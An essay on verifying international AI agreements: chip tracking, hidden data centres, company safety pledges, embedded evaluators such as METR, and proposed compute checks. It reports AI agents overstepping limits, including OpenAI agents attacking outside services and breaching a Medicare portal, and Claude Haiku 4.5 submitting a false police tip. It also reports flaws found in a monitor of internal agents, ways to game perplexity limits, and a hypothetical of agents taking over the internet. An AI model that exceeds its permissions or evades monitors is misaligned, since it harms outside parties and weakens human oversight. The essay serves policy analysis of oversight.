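The supply of chips is probably the best reason for optimism about verifying AI agreements. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. No supply chain in biology is this concentrated. Iraq's imports of growth media exposed its bioweapons program partly because foreign firms kept sales records, and every country that wants advanced chips today has to leave a similar paper trail, except perhaps any that learn to make their own.

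Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were all as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for fifty runs of the size that Parshall describes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect smuggled ones as they might detect uranium.

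AI data centres are also easy to detect only above a certain size. Satellites can reliably pick out one that draws more than 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles a hospital's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. A determined state could hide larger clusters. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even 100,000 chips could go under the sea, although this would make sense only for an owner who cared more about secrecy than cost, and that a converted mine would be easier to maintain. Such a cluster needs about 130 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some aircraft carriers' reactors generate power on that scale, so a state could supply it off the grid.

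### Why the advantage may not last

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed compute threshold restrains less every year. Parshall uses a rate of threefold a year for recent efficiency gains, and 50% a year for gains under a treaty that restricted research. At the faster rate, a cheat could match the 20,000-chip run two years later with about 2,200 chips, far too few for satellites to detect. At the slower rate, it would need about 8,900, which is near the limit of what satellites can detect. Inspectors who monitor only data centres therefore depend on limits to research, and research is much harder to monitor.

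Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, see a related problem in how fast AI changes. The inspection rules of the 1997 chemical treaty still mostly work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They also doubt that an inspectorate could keep its staff, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

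Their third contrast is less convincing. They write that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas a cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. But a cluster is comparable to a chemical plant, which can also make either pesticides or chemical weapons. The real difference is that a chemist can identify sarin in a sample. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that missile inspectors could settle a dispute by measuring neutrons, but no test of a finished AI model yet gives a result that all experts would accept.

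Fujimoto and Benz also stress that private companies, not governments, are developing AI. This makes negotiations harder, because companies have their own reasons to race. But it may help inspectors, since companies publish financial accounts, and their employees can change jobs and talk to reporters. Biopreparat scientists could not safely do either. The benefit would disappear if a government moved the work into a secret program.

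The most serious difference is the size of the prize. Lewis, writing for CEPA, describes biological weapons as easy to make but hard to use. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that armies had conventional substitutes for chemical and biological weapons in most roles, while both military and economic competition push AI forward, so an agreement limiting one kind of competition would leave the other in place. A decisive prize makes cheating much harder to deter, as the payoff model showed. Gan also finds that rivals with similar resources have less time to react. During a pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

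Higher stakes can also make governments more willing to accept inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found the verification problems for nuclear weapons and AI broadly similar, and expected states to resist burdensome checks on AI mainly because they did not yet consider its dangers a priority. A serious accident could change that quickly. No comparable shock has led governments to accept inspections of biology, not even learning about the Soviet program, but most of them never thought germ weapons could decide a war.

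The National Institute for Public Policy rejects the comparison. It considers counting and capping AI like a weapon a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs, namely compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to a treaty that counts AI systems but a poor one to a limit on training, because inspectors can measure two of those inputs, chips and energy.

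### Research, everyday use and theft

Much of what could make AI dangerous, most clearly research on better algorithms, does not require a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody can find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to learn which of its discoveries work at larger scale.

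AI researchers are easier to count than AI chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to the most advanced AI, about as many as worked in the Soviet bioweapons program alone. If governments made the research a crime, Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This seems reasonable for companies and universities that obey the law, but it gives little evidence about a project that a government orders. The Soviet Union showed that tens of thousands of people can keep such a project going for years. AI systems that do research would also make monitoring researchers less effective, because a developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, and the copies have no friends they might tell about the project.

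Inference, or running a finished model, poses a different problem. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without more training. A developer could also set thousands of copies to work on designing the next model. The copies could be in different buildings and would run on the same chips that serve paying customers. To tell permitted from forbidden use, an inspector would have to know what people were asking the model to do, much as judging compliance with the Convention requires knowing what a flask of anthrax is for. This is the part of AI that most resembles biology and that the dead zone seems to describe best.

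A thief who copies a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, gets the trained model without the chips, electricity or months of training that might have attracted attention. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The country that lost the file may have kept every promise it made. A stolen germ culture is just as easy to carry, but the thief would still need factories to grow, dry and load the agent. A thief with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them, so an inventory of chips would still be useful after a theft.

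### Who decides what is good enough

These comparisons don't determine how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley draws on the scholar Nancy Gallagher, who argues in her history of nuclear verification that what counts as "adequate" is a political choice. Instruments have known limits and false alarms have measurable rates, but politicians decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, as in the 1963 dispute over whether to require seven inspections or three.

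Another dispute concerned decoupling, in which a country sets off a nuclear test inside a huge underground cavity to muffle the shock. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and what other traces the tester would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed that cheating would be easy and said that any remaining possibility of it ruled out a treaty. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science alone did not settle how much risk was acceptable.

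The same dispute is likely to arise over compute. Suppose inspectors can usually find a secret cluster of 10,000 chips but seldom find one of 1,000. A minister who worries only about the largest training runs would call that adequate, while one who expects efficiency gains to continue would call it useless, even if they agreed on every figure. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be attempts to kill an agreement, presented as engineering requirements.

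American policy around 1970 supports Gallagher's view. Officials did not value germ weapons, and they demanded much stronger checks on chemical weapons, which they did value. They wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders saw germ weapons the same way. A government that doubts AI will ever be decisive could make the same mistake by accepting weak checks on a rival that does not share those doubts.

Daley proposes that rivals test possible checks together before their negotiating positions harden, using agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave and a panel that both sides trust. An international group of scientists did this for detecting nuclear tests, and spent two decades on methods that the comprehensive test ban treaty later adopted. An AI group would have to work in much shorter cycles, because a compute threshold that took two decades to test would be obsolete long before a treaty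 could adopt it.

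## AI restraint pledges and what outsiders could check, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have been promising to limit their own work since 2023, so there is some evidence of how long such promises last and how much outsiders can learn about them. As with a treaty, it matters whom a pledge binds and on what conditions, what an outsider would see if someone broke it, and what the consequences would be. Most of the pledges don't specify any consequences.

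### If-then promises and how they changed

The earliest pledges were if-then commitments. A company set a danger threshold in advance, such as a model being able to help a person with little training make a biological weapon, and promised specific safeguards if its tests showed that a model had reached it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

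These were mostly unilateral promises, since a company's duty to stop did not depend on its competitors. That changed within two years of the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training when its safeguards fell short. It recast the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry and promised regular public risk reports instead.

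In the payoff model, a company that sees holding back alone as its worst outcome would be expected to make these changes, because its choice depends on how confident it is that its rivals will also hold back. The changes were at least public, so anyone could compare the old text with the new one. Foreign governments could not do this with Soviet policy on anthrax.

A company can also leave the wording of its pledge unchanged and dispute whether the condition has been met. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think crossing it "should not count", because people rushing to release a model will find reasons why it does not. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them when a decision is pending.

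METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has twice reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model, and METR thought it had too few respondents and too coarse questions to reveal much about the overall risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A pledge that takes effect at a threshold is hard to enforce when even a careful outsider with access to private data can only call it "plausible" that the threshold has been crossed.

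In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani graded 16 companies on the eight promises that companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric for each promise and based the scores on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

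Those zeros are hard to interpret because a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. The study therefore measures how much evidence of compliance companies offer, much as a count of yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention measures reporting rather than compliance. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades reflect what the panel considers good practice, so a company could keep every promise and still get a low grade.

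### Amodei's plan and its one unilateral step

By 2026 the companies were asking for outside pressure. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold, and that the government be able to block a release, as American regulators can ground an aircraft. In July, AI employees wrote a letter asking Washington for help with pacing AI development, but the letter was not binding.

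*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. Besides the acceleration in AI research, Amodei gave as a reason the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked outside services. A group of AI agents with the same disregard for instructions and greater skill might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, he wrote. The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models.
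2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting observers, whatever others did. That step doesn't limit the company's pace of development. Any limits come in the second and third steps, which depend on others. In 1972, by contrast, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention accepted a limit without inspectors. Admitting observers first is useful because observers who already know a company's normal pace are better able to notice whether it later slows down.

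The responses came within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but announced no commitment. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

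The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on every company's speed tends to preserve the current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top. But the motive matters less in the case of embedded evaluators, who inspect only the company that admits them. It would matter much more when companies negotiated the second step, since a leading company could propose limits that its followers found harder to meet.

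Amodei thinks a unilateral step can be worth taking because other companies may follow. In the November sequel, he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Altman's quick reply fits this account, as does the earlier spread of if-then commitments. But companies also copied the loosening of those commitments, and Anthropic was the last of the three to loosen its own.

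### Promises made at the White House

On 29 September, less than three weeks after the essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that it calls for:

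- controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find

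Outsiders could easily check parts of this list, such as whether a company has a board committee and an outside auditor. Only the auditor could tell whether the controls work. The accord also does not limit the speed of development, so a company could satisfy all four layers while developing AI as fast as it liked.

The accord adds no legal requirements. It mentions that laws might eventually make sense, but the signatories took on the measures regardless. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

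On the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This looks like a costly signal, the kind that Patell and Guest say might make a promise credible, and anyone can check whether the shares are on sale. But the cost is uncertain, because Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Outsiders would also see the same delay whether or not the company's safety decisions improved.

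OpenAI had made another visible gesture in August, when it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Outsiders can see a release date, but not whether work on the next model slowed down too or whether employees were already using the delayed one to build it.

### What the two governments promised

Governments have promised much less than companies. In September the White House hosted a Chinese state visit and took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in a footnote to the November essay. The hotline would not limit what either country may build. It most resembles Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, under which members agree to consult one another about problems. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped American system attacked Chinese networks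 and Beijing took it for a deliberate act, but only if the country with the problem chose to call.

ABC News lists further agreements that Amodei thinks are possible, starting with the most feasible. Governments could ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be the hardest to agree on.

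The first option is probably the easiest to sign because it asks governments to give up so little, which also made the 1972 treaty easy to sign. It would share that treaty's weakness too, because whether an activity was legal would depend on its purpose. On the speed limit, Amodei compares slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" with Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side its deterrent. This explains why rivals might agree to a limit, but not how they would check it. Satellites could count missile silos, but rivals would first have to agree on how to measure the rate of progress.

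### Looking for something to measure

Part 2 of the essay, from November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and general pacing of frontier development. Amodei says Anthropic has taken its own first steps towards these principles and hopes to formalise them over time.

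The same essay contains a promise that no outsider could check. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is a belief held by the company's leaders, who would also decide whether it had changed. They may be sincere, as Nixon's officials were in 1969, but a rival can't base its plans on their promise.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closer to a limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This restraint is conditional in both senses used here, because it depends on other companies joining and each limit holds only until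 a company meets a stated test.

The suggested metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next. If a model gives the right word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the geometric mean is one quarter, so the perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

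Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A company near the limit could keep making its model better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

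A company could game perplexity and make its model appear much weaker by blending the model's predictions half and half with random guesses from the whole vocabulary. The right word's probability would roughly halve, so the perplexity would roughly double. But the ranking of words would stay the same, and so would the model's first choice at every point. An evaluator could not detect this from the reported number alone, so even a good measure needs someone inside the company who can examine the system that staff use.

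The table compares the pledges and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Pledge | Who is bound | Condition | What outsiders can observe | Who checks | Consequence of a breach | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments (2023–24) | Each company that made one | A model reaches a danger threshold | Published policies and test results | The company, with some outside reviews | Criticism | Yes, in looser form |
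| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | None | The evaluators' reports | The evaluators and the press | Criticism | Since 15 October |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | None stated | The evaluators' reports | The evaluators and the press | Criticism | Promised in September |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | None | Auditors and board committees | Auditors and board committees | None in law | Signed 29 September |
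| Incident hotline | United States and China | An incident occurs | Almost nothing | Each government | None known | Steps taken in September |
| Anthropic's promise to stop | Anthropic | Its leaders decide AI cannot be built safely | Nothing until it stops | Nobody | None | A statement in an essay |
| Coordinated pacing (Amodei's second and third steps) | Companies, then governments | Others agree | Not yet defined | Evaluators, for companies | Not yet defined | No, a proposal |
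| OpenAI's capability limits | Companies that agree | Safeguards are adequate for the next limit | Perplexity, if companies report it honestly | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | No, a proposal |

The pledges in force mostly concern access and procedure. Pledges to limit capability are still proposals, except for the if-then commitments, the oldest group, which companies have loosened.

### What the evaluators saw

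Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic said an evaluator should neither hold equity in the company it evaluates nor depend on it financially or operationally. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish reasoned conclusions.

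Press reports of the terms seemed to conflict. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the six evaluators could publish their findings without a company veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, because a company that cannot block a conclusion may still be able to remove the evidence for it.

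Before the announcement, METR had begun assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks from 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

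According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it gave readers a more comfortable impression than the private version did, and only someone who had read both, as the evaluators had, could point this out.

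Anthropic could decline individual requests for access, although METR said it received more than it expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, when METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it. Amodei had described the evaluators as part of an effort to "redouble" safety work, and the division of compute is one of the few figures that could show whether the company had done so. Companies may have ordinary reasons to drop a check, but their power to do so is a weakness of inspection by consent, similar to Russia's control over which buildings its visitors could enter.

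METR could see more than it could publish. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts.

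Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is convenient for the company, but it is also consistent with wanting to slow the race, since publishing methods for faster research would speed the race up. METR is acting much like the third-party monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggested, and the public has to trust its verdict.

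### Whether an evaluator could confirm a slowdown

The evaluators' main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The benchmark evidence alone gave 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

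If Anthropic now promised to slow down by a quarter, from twice the old rate to one and a half times, evaluators could not tell from benchmarks whether it had kept the promise, because the new rate would be well inside the range that METR already considers possible. A promise to halve the rate would be easier to check, but the results might still be ambiguous after only a few months. A speed limit between countries would have the same problem, and monitors would have much less access. Evaluators could more easily check promises about discrete acts, such as not starting a certain training run or not letting AI agents launch experiments without human approval.

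SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR lacked independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where conflict-of-interest rules would bar accountants from auditing people they had lived with or dated. During the later assessment, one METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work.

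The record since then is mixed. METR had already publicly criticised Anthropic's February report, and in November it disclosed the redactions, the abandoned check and its doubts about the threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have written something milder. But the abandoned check supports Gyges's point about authority, as does METR's remark that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a regulator and the bank cannot remove them.

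Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for accepting these weaknesses. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the July attack by OpenAI's models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, which nobody can test by questioning a model. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

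Evaluators are least prepared for deliberate deception. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and on further private evidence that Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. METR's staff said at the time that their methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Six evaluators with badges and laptops are more likely to notice something than two or three reading documents, especially if employees are willing to talk to them. But the evaluators would still see only what the company's own systems showed them, and they would not see a government project in another building.

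### Late reports of accidents

Where no evaluator is present, outsiders rely on companies to report their own failures, and may not learn of them for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

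In July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

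The companies can fairly reply that they disclosed these cases. The police site had marked the tip as spam, so without the disclosure the department would probably never have learned that an AI system had sent it. Self-reporting revealed what outside monitoring had missed, even though it somewhat hurt the companies' reputations. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, so it was not hiding everything. The Soviet government, by contrast, was still blaming the Sverdlovsk deaths on bad meat nine years after the leak.

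Part of the delay arose because Anthropic first had to find out what its own model had done, which makes the Philadelphia case more like the CIA's forgotten toxin than a covert violation. A company cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed, and there is reason to think companies miss some. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

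Part of it may have come from reluctance to act. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside the company knew of the danger, and the public learned of their warnings from a newspaper. An Anthropic researcher resigned that September with a public warning about the technology. The people who signed the July letter have also shown that they care about the subject, and they would probably notice if their own company broke a promise to slow down.

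Accident reports are weak evidence of how companies would behave under a real limit. Admitting that an agent misused a website embarrasses a company only briefly and may even make it look responsible, whereas a company that admitted to a forbidden training run would have to give up the advantage the run was meant to bring. A company could therefore report its accidents reliably and still conceal a deliberate violation.

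The delays would also be harmful under an agreement. In Gan's model of a pause, the leading country has less than six months to respond to a breakout after two years, and a three-month delay like the one in Australia would use up more than half of that. Late reporting also limits the hotline between Washington and Beijing, because a government can't call its rival about an incident that a company hasn't yet reported to it.

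## Methods proposed for checking an AI agreement, and their tests

A government cannot learn from company evaluators or accident reports whether another government is training AI in secret. Daley works through an example of an agreement that would need stronger checks. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and neither would let such a run go ahead undeclared or unmonitored. Neither country would have to slow down, but each would give up the ability to surprise the other.

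Each government would need to know where the other's chips are, what the declared chips are computing, and whether anyone is running an undeclared cluster. Most research on these questions assumes that the cheat has a government's resources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers well-funded states that try to subvert the checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers states determined to hide violations, but covers only rules about thousands of chips running for months. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions but still concludes that, with serious effort, governments could check AI work in data centres within a few years.

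### How low to set the threshold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, has written the most detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

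At full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. Someone with one unregistered cluster could therefore barely reach the banned level, but someone with many could easily pass it by training one model across all of them, so the draft also restricts research into that technique.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. Developers have already exceeded it, since DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Other proposals allow far more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Parshall's secret run on 20,000 H100s is at the top of that range, while a run at the bottom would need only about 20 H100s over the same two years. A low limit leaves more room for efficiency gains, but a cheater can exceed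 it with equipment that fits in a small room.

### Counting the chips

MIRI's online draft agreement would give each government 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared sites and list every chip. Governments would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction. Iraq secretly destroyed its germ weapons and could never prove it afterwards, which shows why that rule is useful.

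Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says governments could do this immediately if they gave inspectors access. A chip register would work like UNSCOM's growth-media accounting, by comparing what suppliers sold with what the owner can show. Chips suit this method better than growth media because nobody can claim to have used them up.

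Chips might also report their locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the time each answer took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and today's chips are probably not secure enough to stop a state from extracting it.

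Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden existing chips only once, when the agreement starts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a deal between Washington and Beijing called Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, partly from the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC.

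The missing 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. If each were as powerful as an H100 and they all worked together, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about seven weeks. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for detection. That many could complete the run in about ten days.

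According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Plan A argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the projects the deal allows in the open. This is a good argument for the reference agreement, under which declared projects continue, but a poor one for a halt like MIRI's, because the secret project would then be the only one making progress.

### Chips rented abroad

A company in one country can rent chips in another over the internet. A register organised by location would list those chips correctly under the host country but would not show who was using them. A developer could also split its computing among several cloud providers, so that its total passed the threshold although no single provider had seen a large run.

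Daley classes this as a problem of accounting and attribution, and notes that a real agreement between the United States and China would depend on the other states that host chips and cloud services. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include reports on how owners use their chips, but only two require cloud providers to check who their customers are, and one restricts access for countries outside the agreement.

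The obvious fix is to count chip-hours by customer as well as by location, and to have one body add up the reports from every provider. The host countries would have to join, and providers would have to reveal their customers to an international office. If either refused, investigators could still look for chip rentals through financial intelligence, as Scher suggests.

### What the declared chips are computing

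In a declared data centre, inspectors could check the operator's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. The operator would save snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen intervals between snapshots on the same data and compare the results. If a tenth of the intervals in the log were false, repeating 30 would expose at least one false interval about 96% of the time.

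This requires a computing facility that both governments trust not to leak the rival's code and data, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". The comparison is also imperfect. AI chips do low-precision arithmetic in parallel, so two runs of the same program can differ slightly even when nobody cheats, and a cheat could hide information in the differences or blame them for a mismatch. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which studies the problem for models answering users, statistical checks can limit this hidden channel but not eliminate it. The paper investigates making the results match exactly.

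Re-running also checks only the work the operator has logged, so inspectors need to add up the verified work and compare it with everything the chips could have done. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors cannot account for 5% of their time. By Parshall's assumptions, that spare capacity would take about eight years to reach a threshold of 10^27 FLOP but only three days to reach one of 10^24, so the gap would be acceptable only under the higher threshold.

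Power meters could show whether the unexplained work looks like training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange updates, roughly once a second, so the building's power use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm that needs only a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations where the operator did not hide training runs, it caught at least 96% of them, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

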